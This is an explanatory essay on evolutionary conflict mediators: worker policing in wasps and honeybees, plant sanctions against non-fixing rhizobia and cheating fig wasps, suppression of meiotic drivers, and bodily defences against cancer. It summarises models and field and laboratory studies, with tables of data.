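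Consider a colony of n workers in which none lays. Let S be the survival of a worker-laid egg relative to a queen-laid egg, and let Q be the number of male eggs that the queen lays for each one that a laying worker produces. A worker that starts laying replaces a fraction S/Q of the queen's sons with her own. But her lost labour lowers the colony's output of males and new queens by 1/n. The model halves Frank's values for males, so a son counts for 1/2 and a brother for 1/4. A sister that becomes a queen counts for r, the relatedness among workers. Laying therefore pays if

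(S/Q)(1/2 − 1/4) > (1/n)(1/4 + r), or S > (1 + 4r)Q/n

In the model's honeybee colony (n = 35,000, Q = 25, r = 0.3), policing has to be more than 99.8% effective to ensure that no worker gains by laying eggs. In a hornet colony of 400, 97.7% is enough. Large colonies need stricter policing because each worker's labour is a smaller share of the total.

Without policing, many workers should lay eggs, but not all, because a colony where none work would raise no brood. In a large colony, the predicted share of workers that lay is (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the relatedness between workers. This share is 14% when the queen has one mate, 33% with two and 54% with ten. Relatedness alone is therefore too low to explain colonies in which almost no workers lay.

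### Ten species compared

In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested the prediction in nine wasp species and the honeybee. They counted a worker as laying if dissection showed active ovaries. They measured the effectiveness of policing as one minus the relative survival of worker-laid eggs.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Laying workers, queen present | Laying workers, no queen |
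|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
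| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

In colonies with a queen, fewer workers lay eggs where policing is more effective (correlation −0.94, P = 0.00004), and the relationship remains strong after correcting for shared ancestry. Higher relatedness is correlated with more laying in these colonies (+0.82), the opposite of what we would expect if workers held back only to help their relatives. In queenless colonies, where policing normally stops, higher relatedness is correlated with less laying (−0.79). Wenseleers and Ratnieks conclude that low relatedness leads to strict policing, which keeps workers from laying.

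The correlation makes deterrence plausible, but it can't establish the direction of causation. Policing may be more effective in some species because something else keeps most workers from laying, which leaves fewer eggs to find. Colony size could also affect both policing and laying. The hornet and the tree wasp have the same relatedness, and the hornet has stricter policing and fewer laying workers, as the theory predicts, but its colonies are also several times larger. Nine of the ten species belong to one family of wasps, so the comparison can't separate all these influences.

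Predicting the size of the effect is a harder test of the model than predicting its direction. Given the measured effectiveness of policing, the full acquiescence model predicts that no workers lay eggs in the common wasp or the hornet, close to the observed 1% and 3%. Using the egg-laying rates from the filmed tree wasp colonies, it predicts that about 5% of workers lay in that species, compared with 9% observed. But it predicts about 49% for the honeybee, compared with 0.07% observed.

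The honeybee prediction is so high because three estimates of policing effectiveness, from 97.7% to 98.5%, fall short of the 99.8% that the model requires. Policing could explain the honeybee's restraint if the queen laid about 250 male eggs, instead of 25, for each one laid by a laying worker. Otherwise, something else must be restraining the workers. In this model, policing explains the honeybee's restraint less well than that of any other species, although the honeybee is the standard example of deterrence by policing.

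In a much larger comparison, *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026) examined a more permanent kind of restraint. They classified 546 ant species by what their workers can physically produce. Workers are completely sterile in 42% of the species, and this sterility has evolved about 17 times. The researchers used several methods to work out the order of changes on the ant family tree and found support for the idea that larger colonies favoured the loss of workers' ability to reproduce.

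If policing were equally effective everywhere, the acquiescence model would predict more laying in larger colonies, not less. The ant result could still fit the model if larger colonies police more effectively, as honeybees and common wasps seem to do. Turner and colleagues tested colony size, number of queens and number of mates, but not how effective policing was, so their result doesn't show whether policing led to sterility. The same methods could test whether strict policing usually evolved before workers stopped laying.

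### Colonies without a queen

The rise in worker laying when a colony loses its queen seems to be the best evidence that policing deters cheating. In the honeybee, the share of workers that lay rises from 0.07% to 36%. But it barely changes in the Norwegian and Saxon wasps, even though policing in colonies with a queen is 94% and 87.5% effective, respectively. The wasp samples were fairly small, at 149 to 201 workers per figure, but they show no sign that policing had deterred those workers from laying.

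Losing the queen also changes more than policing. A queenless colony can raise only males, so an idle worker no longer reduces the production of new queens. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004), in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*, calculate that the share of laying workers should then be 1 − r, or 70% in the honeybee. In nine of the ten species, the observed share is well below that. Laying may therefore reduce a colony's output more than the simplest model assumes. If so, the model also overstates the amount of laying that policing has to prevent.

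The queen's chemical signals disappear with her too. According to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (Oi, Brown and colleagues, 2020), common wasp queens produce pheromones that directly suppress workers' reproduction and also mark the queens' eggs so that workers can recognise them. This doesn't rule out acquiescence, because Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues suggest that workers use the pheromone as a sign that the queen is present and respond in their own interests. On this view, the pheromone triggers the workers' restraint, which evolved because of policing.

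*Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)*, by Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, describes an unusual colony that kept policing after it had lost its queen and failed to replace her. Even so, 12.6% of its workers had active ovaries, and they laid many eggs. Policing was evidently not enough to keep these workers from laying, though a single colony is weak evidence.

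The model describes selection over many generations, which can favour workers that rarely activate their ovaries even if workers don't notice policing. Olejarz and colleagues think workers are unlikely to adjust their laying in response to policing within their own lifetimes. Egg eating may change only what later generations inherit. Direct aggression can act faster, by changing the behaviour of the worker attacked. In some ants, attacks can make a laying worker's ovaries shrink.

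Queen development provides a separate test that doesn't involve removing the queen. In *Melipona* stingless bees, future queens and workers grow in identical closed cells with similar amounts of food, so workers can't control which larvae become queens. Between 5% and 14% of females become queens, far more than the colony needs. In a related bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, larvae in worker cells can become dwarf queens, but workers kill most of them. A dwarf queen is about 5% as likely as a normal queen to survive to head a colony, and 0.6% of females in worker cells become dwarf queens. This pattern fits acquiescence well, although dwarf queens also lay fewer eggs, which would discourage the strategy even without policing.

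### Workers that evade policing

If policing removes the benefit of ordinary cheating, selection should favour ways of evading policing. In some "anarchistic" lines of honeybees, workers lay eggs that escape policing. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a southern African subspecies, do the same in colonies of a neighbouring subspecies. Ratnieks and Wenseleers suggest that these eggs may chemically mimic those of a queen. Policing depends on workers telling worker-laid eggs from queen-laid ones, so successful mimicry removes the penalty even if other workers police just as hard.

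Something similar may happen on a smaller scale in tree wasps. Their colonies destroyed 58% of worker-laid eggs in the first two hours, but only 16% of the survivors in the next two hours and 4% in the two after that. The surviving eggs may be those that smell most like the queen's, although Wenseleers and colleagues note that eggs may instead become less likely to attract policing as they age.

Other workers avoid policing without disguising their eggs. In two Asian honeybee species, workers enter unrelated queenless colonies, where policing has stopped, and lay their eggs there. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen, who would otherwise eat their eggs. The acquiescence model leaves out these responses because it only allows a worker to lay in her own colony or not lay at all.

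## Host sanctions against partners that do not cooperate

Conflict mediators can act between species as well as within a colony, as when honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers. Peas, soybeans and other legumes house soil bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which the plant needs to grow, and the plant supplies them with carbon compounds from photosynthesis. When a nodule breaks down, some of its bacteria return to the soil.

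This conversion, called nitrogen fixation, takes energy that a bacterium could use to reproduce. A strain that had a plant to itself would benefit from a well-nourished host, but several strains usually share a plant, and each gains by saving energy while the others feed the plant. A plant can't inherit good bacteria from its parent, because each generation acquires its bacteria from the soil, as *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* explains. Peas also can't keep out poor strains, even those that fix no nitrogen, because infection happens long before fixation, according to *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness*.

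### How a plant can select for fixation

In 2002 Stuart West and colleagues argued that bacteria on a shared plant will fix much nitrogen only if the plant gives less to nodules that fix less, which is a sanction. A small model in the style of Frank's shows why. Let y be the share of its energy that a strain puts into fixing nitrogen, and y_g the average for the plant. Suppose that the plant's growth, and so the total it can give its nodules, is proportional to y_g. Each nodule's share of that total is proportional to (y/y_g)^σ, where σ is the strictness of the sanction. At σ = 0 all nodules receive the same, and at σ = 1 a nodule that fixes half as much receives half as much. A strain's fitness is then

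w = (1 − y) × y_g × (y/y_g)^σ

Frank's method for finding the resting point gives

y/(1 − y) = r + σ(1 − r)

where r is the relatedness among the bacteria on one plant. It is 0.1 if ten unrelated strains share the plant equally, as in this table.

| Strictness, σ | Energy spent on fixation | Fitness of the bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.229 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.250 |
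| 2 | 66% | 0.226 |

A single strain with no rivals would spend 50%, so a sanction with a strictness of 1 makes ten strains behave like one. It also triples their fitness, because they live on a bigger plant. Stricter sanctions get the plant more nitrogen but reduce the bacteria's fitness.

The model assumes that the plant can detect how much nitrogen each nodule delivers and can reduce the supply to one nodule without affecting the others.

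### What the host gains at once

Sanctions must also benefit the plant, or the genes for them would not spread. West, Kiers and colleagues modelled this benefit in *Sanctions and mutualism stability* and found that plants can gain by supplying more to the nodules that fix more nitrogen. Suppose a plant has ten units of carbon for ten nodules, and no nodule can use more than two units. Five nodules return one unit of nitrogen per unit of carbon, and the other five return 0.43. Feeding all ten equally yields 7.15 units of nitrogen, while feeding only the five better ones yields 10. The plant keeps the whole gain, so it doesn't face the second-order free riding that hinders policing among equals.

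Frank pointed out that a host may gain nothing immediately from other kinds of control, such as suppressing competition among its symbionts, the organisms that live in it. Suppose that hosts usually contain five unrelated lineages, like the earlier group of five without policing, and that a mutant host admits only one. That lineage no longer has rivals, but its genes still make it compete as hard as before, so output stays at 20% of its potential. Restraint would take many symbiont generations to evolve.

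A host gene that suppresses competition among symbionts can spread if the host's offspring inherit the improved symbionts along with it. Legumes, however, release their bacteria into the soil, where neighbouring plants can also acquire them, so the benefit may go to other hosts. Sanctions avoid this problem because the plant can use the carbon it saves within the same season.

### Soybean nodules without nitrogen

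In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested for sanctions by preventing cooperative bacteria from fixing nitrogen. They grew soybeans with a single bacterial strain and replaced the air around some nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained only a trace of nitrogen gas. This cut fixation to an estimated 1% of normal. Because both treatments used the same strain, genetic differences between strains couldn't explain any difference between the treatments.

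The researchers prevented nitrogen fixation in whole root systems (11 pairs of plants, harvested after three months), half of a divided root system (12 plants, five weeks) and single nodules (six experiments, ten days). At all three scales, the bacteria in normal air, which could fix nitrogen, became more numerous. Preventing fixation reduced the bacteria's reproductive success by about half. About twice as many bacteria entered the surrounding sand or water from the fixing roots, and bacteria from fixing nodules also survived better during five months in sand.

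The half-root and single-nodule results are the most convincing, because a plant with both fixing and non-fixing nodules can favour one kind over the other. A plant whose nodules all stop fixing runs short of nitrogen and has less to give any of them. The bacteria themselves probably didn't run out of nitrogen, since by the researchers' figures even 1% of normal fixation would have let those in a single nodule more than triple in ten days.

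The experiment measured the penalty for not fixing nitrogen but perhaps not the full benefit. A mutant that doesn't fix nitrogen can put the saved energy into growth, but bacteria prevented from fixing it by altered air may not save as much. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* makes this point about a later experiment that used the same method. If sanctions halve a strain's reproduction, cheating is still advantageous when the saved energy would more than double reproduction without sanctions.

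In a later experiment, Kiers (2006) set nitrogen fixation at about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% and 100% of its potential. Bacterial fitness rose with fixation, so soybean sanctions seem to be graded rather than all-or-nothing.

### Sanctions that depend on the alternatives

Mediocre nitrogen-fixing strains are common in the field, while strains that fix no nitrogen are rare. Westhoek and colleagues modelled how a plant should treat a mediocre strain and tested the predictions on peas in 2021. Nodules with the mediocre strain grew large and healthy when the only alternative was a strain that fixed nothing, but stayed small and white when a better strain was present. In that case, their carbon supply fell before any difference in size appeared, and they later contained fewer living bacteria.

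In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, Underwood and Poole (2026) repeated the test with smaller differences between strains. Their three strains were nearly identical genetically but fixed nitrogen at 100%, 67% and 43% of the normal rate. The table compares the size of each strain's nodules with their size when it was the only strain on the plant.

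| Strain | With the 100% strain | With the 67% strain | With the 43% strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | | No change | No change |
| 67% | Smaller | | No change |
| 43% | Smaller | Smaller | |

The distance between the two strains' nodules did not affect the plant's response. When Underwood and Poole divided a pea plant's roots between two pots, the poorer strain's nodules were just as stunted when the better strain was in the other pot as when both strains were in both pots. The response must therefore depend on a signal or a shortage that reaches the whole root system.

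Underwood and Poole varied the ratio of the best strain to the worst from 1:9 to 9:1 and found that sanctions weakened as the worst strain became more common. The more nodules the worst strain occupied, the larger those nodules grew, until they were almost as large as the best strain's. The carbon example suggests why. If only one of the ten nodules is good, it can use two units of carbon, and the plant does best by giving the other eight units to poor nodules. But in the model with σ, a poor nodule receives the same fraction of a good nodule's supply no matter how common poor nodules are.

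Sanctions of this kind can keep a rare cheat from spreading but may not remove one that is already common. Underwood and Poole suggest that this helps explain why poor strains persist in the wild, and they warn that a good strain farmers add to the soil may fail if it occupies too few nodules. The evidence is indirect, though, because they measured nodule size and didn't count the bacteria inside.

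### Two strains in one nodule

For the bacteria, a nodule is a group, and sanctions make groups of cooperators more productive. If each nodule held one strain, there would be no selection between strains within nodules. But in some samples, more than 20% of nodules are mixed. If two strains are equally common, and a fifth of nodules contain both in equal parts while the rest contain only one, F_ST is 0.80. By Hamilton's rule, nitrogen fixation would then spread if the plant's reward to a nodule exceeded 1.25 times what fixing takes from the bacteria. Sanctions can therefore still favor fixation at this level of mixing, but the reward must be larger than if every nodule held one strain.

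*Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that mixed nodules are common in lupines in the field, which makes mixing more of a problem than if they were rare.

When a nodule contains more than one strain, a plant could still target the less cooperative one by sanctioning individual cells, since each infected plant cell usually holds only one strain. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, looked for this in 21 pea nodules that contained both a normal strain and one that fixed no nitrogen. Pea nodules hold two forms of each strain. Swollen cells called bacteroids fix nitrogen but cannot reproduce, while undifferentiated bacteria don't fix nitrogen but can return to the soil. Both strains had similar numbers of bacteroids, and the plant cells around them broke down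 at the same time. The peas instead treated the whole nodule as mediocre, and it had fewer bacteroids than a pure nodule of fixers but more than a pure nodule of non-fixers.

Underwood and colleagues conclude that sharing a nodule is not a particularly good way for a non-fixing strain to escape sanctions. However, the sanction falls equally on the nitrogen-fixing strain in the same nodule. In mixed nodules, the non-fixing strain also had more undifferentiated bacteria than the fixing strain, and only these bacteria can leave descendants. Selection within mixed nodules therefore seems to favour the non-fixing strain, even though the nodule as a whole does badly.

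Non-fixers also did surprisingly well on their own. After 28 days, their nodules contained more undifferentiated bacteria than the fixers' nodules did, though these bacteria were smaller, a sign of starvation. In the 2021 experiments, the number of living bacteria in sanctioned nodules collapsed only by day 56. The strength of the sanction may depend on how long the plant lives. If a pea died after four weeks, its nodules might release more non-fixers than fixers.

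Not all the evidence agrees. *Managing Friends and Foes* reports that peas do sanction non-fixers within mixed nodules, but less so when aphids attack the plant, whereas sanctions between whole nodules persist under attack. Researchers have also seen plant cells containing non-fixing bacteria break down early in *Lotus*, *Acmispon* and *Mimosa*, but a soybean study found no clear metabolic difference between cells with fixers and cells with non-fixers. In peas, killing bacteroids would not directly harm the bacterial cells that reproduce. In alfalfa, Brar and colleagues reported in 2025 that some non-fixing bacteria escape sanctions and grow as parasites.

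### Figs and their wasps

Female fig wasps enter a fig, pollinate some of its flowers and lay eggs in others. In some species the wasps gather pollen and spread it deliberately, which takes time and energy, while in others pollen sticks to their bodies. As *Foundress numbers and the timing of selective events* mentions, a tree can sanction cheating wasps by dropping a fig that only they have visited. The wasp larvae inside then die.

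In a 2010 study, Charlotte Jandér and Allen Herre compared six pairs of fig and wasp species. They let wasps with and without pollen into figs and counted the offspring. Wasps without pollen had fewer offspring in the species that pollinate actively, but not in those that pollinate passively. In wild populations, they found pollen-free wasps only in the actively pollinating species, and these wasps were rarer where the host's sanctions were stronger.

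We would expect this if sanctions deter cheating over evolutionary time. However, the comparison is small, and related species may share other traits that affect both sanctions and cheating. Still, unlike the legume experiments, it links the strength of sanctions to the frequency of cheats in nature.

The problem of mixed nodules also arises in figs. In a later experiment on one of these species, Jandér, Herre and Ellen Simms found that the tree sanctions whole figs, not individual flowers, so a wasp without pollen escapes sanctions if another wasp brings pollen to the same fig.

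### Punishment or automatic feedback

Some biologists doubt that plants evolved to punish uncooperative partners. A nodule that fixes no nitrogen may do badly simply because the plant stops feeding unproductive tissue. Reviewers of *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation*, a study of *Mimosa*, thought its results fitted this view. In their interpretation, non-fixing bacteria do badly because the plant cells containing them do badly.

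*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) defines enforcement as an action that evolves at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour in a cooperative alliance. By this definition, a host response that evolved only to save carbon isn't enforcement, even if it has the same effect on the bacteria.

In the simplest version of automatic feedback, fixing nitrogen uses energy, so the most active nodules draw the most carbon. Underwood and Poole reject this partly because it would also reward a strain that used energy for its own reproduction. That would harm the plant, but the potential harm doesn't show that plants work differently. Their divided-root result doesn't rule out automatic feedback either, because nodules competing for a limited carbon supply would also affect each other at a distance.

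The soybean experiment is better evidence against this version. In argon, the nitrogen-fixing enzyme at first keeps using energy, but it makes hydrogen instead of ammonia. Within two days, less oxygen was passing into these nodules through a barrier that the plant controls. A carbon shortage should have raised the oxygen level inside instead of lowering it, because starved bacteria use less oxygen. The plant therefore seems to respond to missing nitrogen rather than to low energy use.

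In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) found signs of a more active response in a relative of alfalfa. Nodules with non-fixing bacteria accumulated starch, which suggests that carbon reached the nodule but not the bacteria. The plant also made more of many disease-defence proteins that healthy nodules normally suppress. Most of the bacteria still seemed to stay alive, so these defences may restrain them more than kill them.

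Chen and colleagues also gave some plants with normal bacteria plenty of nitrogen fertiliser, and saw many of the same changes. These bacteria hadn't cheated, but the plant no longer needed them. This suggests the response depends on whether a nodule is worth feeding, which fits the model of West and colleagues, in which sanctions spread because they save the plant resources, whether or not they improve the bacteria.

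## Selfish genes, cancer and the evolution of their suppressors

Conflict can also arise inside a single body, between its genes or between its cells. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene and pass one to each offspring. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives both copies an equal chance of being passed on. This fairness is a conflict mediator, because a gene copy can then spread only by helping the body reproduce, which helps the other copy equally.

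Some genes break this rule. A driver gets into more than half of its carrier's eggs or sperm, often by destroying those that carry the other copy. Suppose a carrier with one copy passes the driver to (1 + e)/2 of its offspring but has a fraction h fewer offspring than a non-carrier. While the driver is rare, its frequency changes by a factor of (1 + e)(1 − h) per generation. If e is 0.4 and h is 0.2, a carrier passes the driver to 70% of its offspring, and the driver's frequency increases by 12% per generation.

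In Scott and West's model (*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, 2019), such a driver spreads until every individual has two copies. It then has no rival copies left to displace, so its advantage disappears, but everyone still has a fifth fewer offspring.

### The parliament of genes

Egbert Leigh's comparison of the genome to a parliament depends on few genes gaining from a driver. Genes close to the driver on the same chromosome tend to be inherited with it and share its advantage. A gene on another chromosome is inherited independently of the driver, so it is exposed to the harm but does not share the advantage. Leigh called the minority that gains a cabal and the rest of the genome the commonwealth. A mutation in the commonwealth that silences the driver can spread, provided that silencing does not itself reduce fitness too much.

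Scott and West work out how cheap it has to be. Let k be the fraction of offspring that an individual loses by suppressing the driver. Once the driver is universal, individuals without the suppressor have a fitness of 1 − h and those with it have a fitness of 1 − k. The suppressor spreads if k is less than h. In one of their examples, k is 0.1 and h is half of e, which gives these results for three drivers:

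| | Weak driver | Medium driver | Strong driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring that inherit it from a carrier with one copy | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| Offspring lost to its harm | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Change in a rare driver per generation | +4.5% | +12% | +8% |
| Change in a rare suppressor once the driver is universal | −5% | +12.5% | +50% |

The weak driver persists because suppressing it would do more damage than the driver itself does. The more harmful a driver is, the faster its suppressor spreads. But weak drivers may not stay weak, because in this example a stronger version of a driver always displaces a weaker one. A driver therefore tends to evolve until it is harmful enough for a suppressor to spread.

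A common suppressor removes the driver's extra transmission. If the suppressor acts only when the driver is present, carriers of the driver still lose k, and the driver dies out. Scott and West expect k to be small in nature because a cell can destroy a gene's RNA before making protein from it.

New drivers keep arising, so the outcome also depends on how long each one has to wait for its suppressor. Let θ be the fraction of the genome that gains from a particular distortion. If drivers arise one at a time, the average distortion over evolutionary time, as a share of a driver's full strength, is approximately

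θ/(1 − θ) × (rate of new drivers per gene)/(rate of new suppressors per gene)

Scott and West estimate that about 4% of the genes in human females would gain from a shift in the sex ratio towards daughters. If drivers and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion is about 4% of full strength. If suppressors arise a tenth as often as drivers per gene, it is about 42%, so the parliament of genes is much less effective at suppressing distortion when suppressors are hard to evolve. Genome size and the overall mutation rate make no difference because they affect drivers and suppressors equally.

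Scott and West use biased meiosis in their model because the arithmetic is simple, but their conclusions concern genes that gain by distorting a trait, such as the sex ratio. The fruit-fly driver *Segregation Distorter* gains by disrupting rival sperm, regardless of what happens to the rest of the body. A driver like this could arise anywhere in the genome, so there is no fixed minority of genes for the majority to suppress. The model therefore explains the fairness of meiosis less well than it explains why traits usually suit the whole organism.

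### Drivers in wild populations

Sex-ratio drivers fit the model well. A driver on the X chromosome of a male fly can kill the sperm that carry his Y chromosome, which leaves him with mostly daughters. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I* explains that this creates strong selection for suppressors, because the rarer sex has a mating advantage. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if only 5% of a population is male, the average male has 19 times as many offspring as the average female. A gene that restores sons then spreads very quickly.

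The fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* has more than one such system. In the Winters system, a gene called *Nmy* destroys the RNA of a driver called *Dox*. According to *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*, one working copy of *Nmy* is enough to stop the distortion, and a related species also has a working copy, so the conflict probably began in a common ancestor. The driver in the Paris system swept through populations in Africa and on Indian Ocean islands less than 20,000 years ago. It comes from a duplicated stretch of DNA spanning six genes. *Sequence Analysis of the Segmental Duplication Responsible for Paris Sex-Ratio Drive* (Fouvry, Ogereau and colleagues, 2011) describes the system as still evolving in the wild.

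As further support, Scott and West note that natural populations of these flies with stronger distortion also have stronger suppression, and that laboratory populations with a driver have evolved suppressors. Crosses between species can separate drivers from their suppressors and distort the sex ratio again, which reveals conflicts that neither species shows on its own.

The timing is better known for the P element, a piece of DNA that copies itself around the genome. Ågren and colleagues report that biologists first detected it in *Drosophila melanogaster* in the 1970s and that American populations took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence it. It has since entered *D. simulans*, where it causes deformities and sterility, though several strains already seem able to silence it. By moving to a new species, the element escaped its suppressors for a time, much as some honeybee workers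 escape policing by laying eggs in queenless colonies.

The butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* has the most extreme frequencies. *Wolbachia*, bacteria that mothers pass on in their eggs, can kill so many male embryos that only a few percent of adults are male. A butterfly gene that keeps males alive can spread within a few generations.

But suppression doesn't always evolve. *Ancient gene drives* describes a sex-ratio driver in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, an abundant North American fly. The driver's frequency falls from about 30% near the US-Mexico border to zero in Canada. This pattern has lasted at least 80 years with no sign of suppression. The populations number in the hundreds of thousands, so suppressor mutations should have had many chances to arise. In Scott and West's basic model, an unsuppressed driver takes over, so something missing from that model must be keeping this one from doing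 so.

### One definition for silencing, sanctions and policing

Ågren and colleagues argue that gene silencing, host sanctions and worker policing are all forms of enforcement. They define the selfishness that an individual experiences as

y = Σ βᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the selfishness of partner i and βᵢ is how much that partner affects the individual. Enforcement lowers y, either by lowering β, as when a host avoids a poor partner, or by lowering z, as when a suppressor silences a driver.

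Enforcement evolved under a wide range of conditions in all six models, which ranged from molecules in a primitive cell to plants and their pollinators. In the first model, sharing a cell favoured molecules that limited each other's copying, but not molecules that limited their own. Enforcement was less likely to evolve, or less effective, when it greatly reduced the enforcer's fitness.

Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, object that this stretches the ordinary meaning of "enforcement" and doesn't sufficiently separate harming defectors from rewarding cooperators. Ågren, Davies and Foster reply that a host can favour good microbes by feeding them or by poisoning their rivals, and that both have the same effect on which microbes spread.

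The critics seem right that the difference between rewards and punishment matters, because when nearly everyone cooperates, rewards take the most resources and punishment takes almost none. A broad definition of enforcement also makes it easier to find everywhere, and Ågren and colleagues modelled systems in which biologists already suspected it. Their models show that enforcement can evolve in very different settings, but not how often it does.

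### How a cancer gets past the body's defences

Most conflict between a body's cells begins with mutation. Ågren and colleagues review several defences against mutant cells that start dividing too fast. DNA damage, or the abnormal growth itself, can trigger programmed cell death. In mammalian blood, many mutations that promote tumours also make a stem cell more likely to turn into a type that no longer divides, and healthy stem cells then replace it. Some tissues push out clumps of cancerous cells, and the immune system can destroy others. Getting past these defences takes several mutations, usually five or six in adult cancers, according to *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025).

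Many of these defences operate inside the mutant cell. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours a cell's self-destruction if it benefits the body's other, nearly identical cells enough. But a mutant lineage can disable its own copies of the genes that restrain it, so this form of policing can fail and allow cancer to develop.

A lineage that gets past these defences can produce about a trillion cells in 40 doublings. But these cells are usually outside the germ line, so they leave no descendants after the body dies. Howe and colleagues therefore distinguish cancers from cheats such as egg-laying workers, whose offspring can inherit the tendency to cheat. Selection among cancer cells is brief, and conditions in a tumour vary from place to place and over time. A tumour may evolve to spread more readily through the body, but it has no time to evolve anything complex.

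### Large animals and Peto's paradox

If every cell had the same chance of becoming cancerous, large and long-lived animals would have far more cancer than small ones. In Lynch's simple formula, the expected risk is proportional to body size times the sixth power of lifespan. Elephants are about 1,300 times as heavy as rock hyraxes, their small relatives, and live about three times as long, so their expected risk is more than a million times as high. Lynch gives a figure of over 13 million, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Yet cancer prevalence is about 4.5% in both animals. This mismatch is known as Peto's paradox, after Richard Peto, who described it in the 1970s by comparing humans with mice.

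Large animals are usually thought to have evolved stronger defences against cancer. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that helps trigger cell death after DNA damage, while humans have one. DNA damage also triggers cell death much more readily in elephant cells than in human cells. Bowhead whales seem to rely on a different defence, DNA repair. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) discusses evidence that they are unusually good at it.

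Researchers came to dispute whether cancer rises with body size at all. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Earlier studies had mostly compared the percentage of animals with cancer in each species. Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of cases and accounted for how many bodies had been examined. They found more cancer in larger species in all four classes and concluded that there was no paradox.

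In *Paradoxical indeed*, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied that Peto never said size made no difference. The puzzle is that cancer increases so much less than the number of cells. They also denied that the finding was new, and an early version of *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* had already reported that tumours increased with adult weight across 292 species. Butler and colleagues themselves say that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as they became larger, so the two sides agree on the point that matters most for conflict mediators. They disagree mainly about what counts as the paradox.

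They disagree more about the evidence for those defences. Butler and colleagues found less cancer in birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size rapidly. For the Asian elephant, this history was associated with a 56% lower predicted prevalence, about what they would expect in an animal a tenth of its size. But their measure doesn't distinguish between rapid evolutionary increases and decreases in size. Compton and colleagues add that defences might lag behind rapid increases, which would lead to more cancer rather than less.

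The data are too sparse to settle such questions. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed several datasets and found that larger mammals had more malignant tumours but were less likely to die of cancer, with wide uncertainty in both results. Many species have records for only 20 to 40 animals. If 10% of a species had cancer, there would be a 12% chance of finding none in 20 bodies. Most of the animals also lived in zoos, where cancer may be more common than in the wild. Even for Asian elephants, Compton and colleagues cite estimates of malignancy from 0.4% to 14.6%.

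### Short generations and lasting adaptations

Cancer cells have a much shorter generation time than the animals they live in, which ought to help them evolve faster than the animals' defences. Drivers lack this advantage because they pass to new bodies at the same rate as their suppressors. But a driver's adaptations survive the death of its carrier, while those of most cancers are lost.

| | Generation time | Adaptations survive the body's death |
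|---|---|---|
| Driver | Same as the host's | Yes |
| Most cancers | Much shorter | No |
| Transmissible cancer | Much shorter | Yes |

Transmissible cancers occur in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams. Their cells move between animals, so selection can improve them over many hosts. Howe and colleagues note that these cells have adaptations for avoiding host defences. The devils' facial tumour seems to spread because the animals vary little in the immune genes for recognising foreign tissue, though they now appear to be evolving resistance. The contest between the tumour and the devils resembles the one between drivers and suppressors, except that the tumour cells can go through many generations for each generation of devils.

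### Keeping a defence that is rarely needed

In Scott and West's model, a suppressor that acts only against an active driver can eliminate that driver, after which the suppressor has neither cost nor benefit. It could then disappear by chance, which would let the same driver return. A suppressor that is always active is more stable because it makes the driver harmless without eliminating it, so any individual that loses the suppressor suffers the driver's full effect.

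Cancer defences never become useless, because every body produces new mutations, but the best level of defence can change. Mice with an overactive *TP53* gene resist cancer but grow more slowly and are less fertile. If an animal's descendants become smaller, they may do better with weaker defences. Erten, Tollis and Kokko (2025), in *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences*, modelled this for the ancestors of birds, which shrank from about 220 kg to less than 1 kg over about 77 million years. Defences with such drawbacks declined if beneficial mutations that weakened them were common. If these were rare, for example because most mutations that weakened defences also harmed other traits, strong defences could persist long after the animals had become small. Flight could also help preserve them, because animals that escape predators live long enough for cancer to matter.

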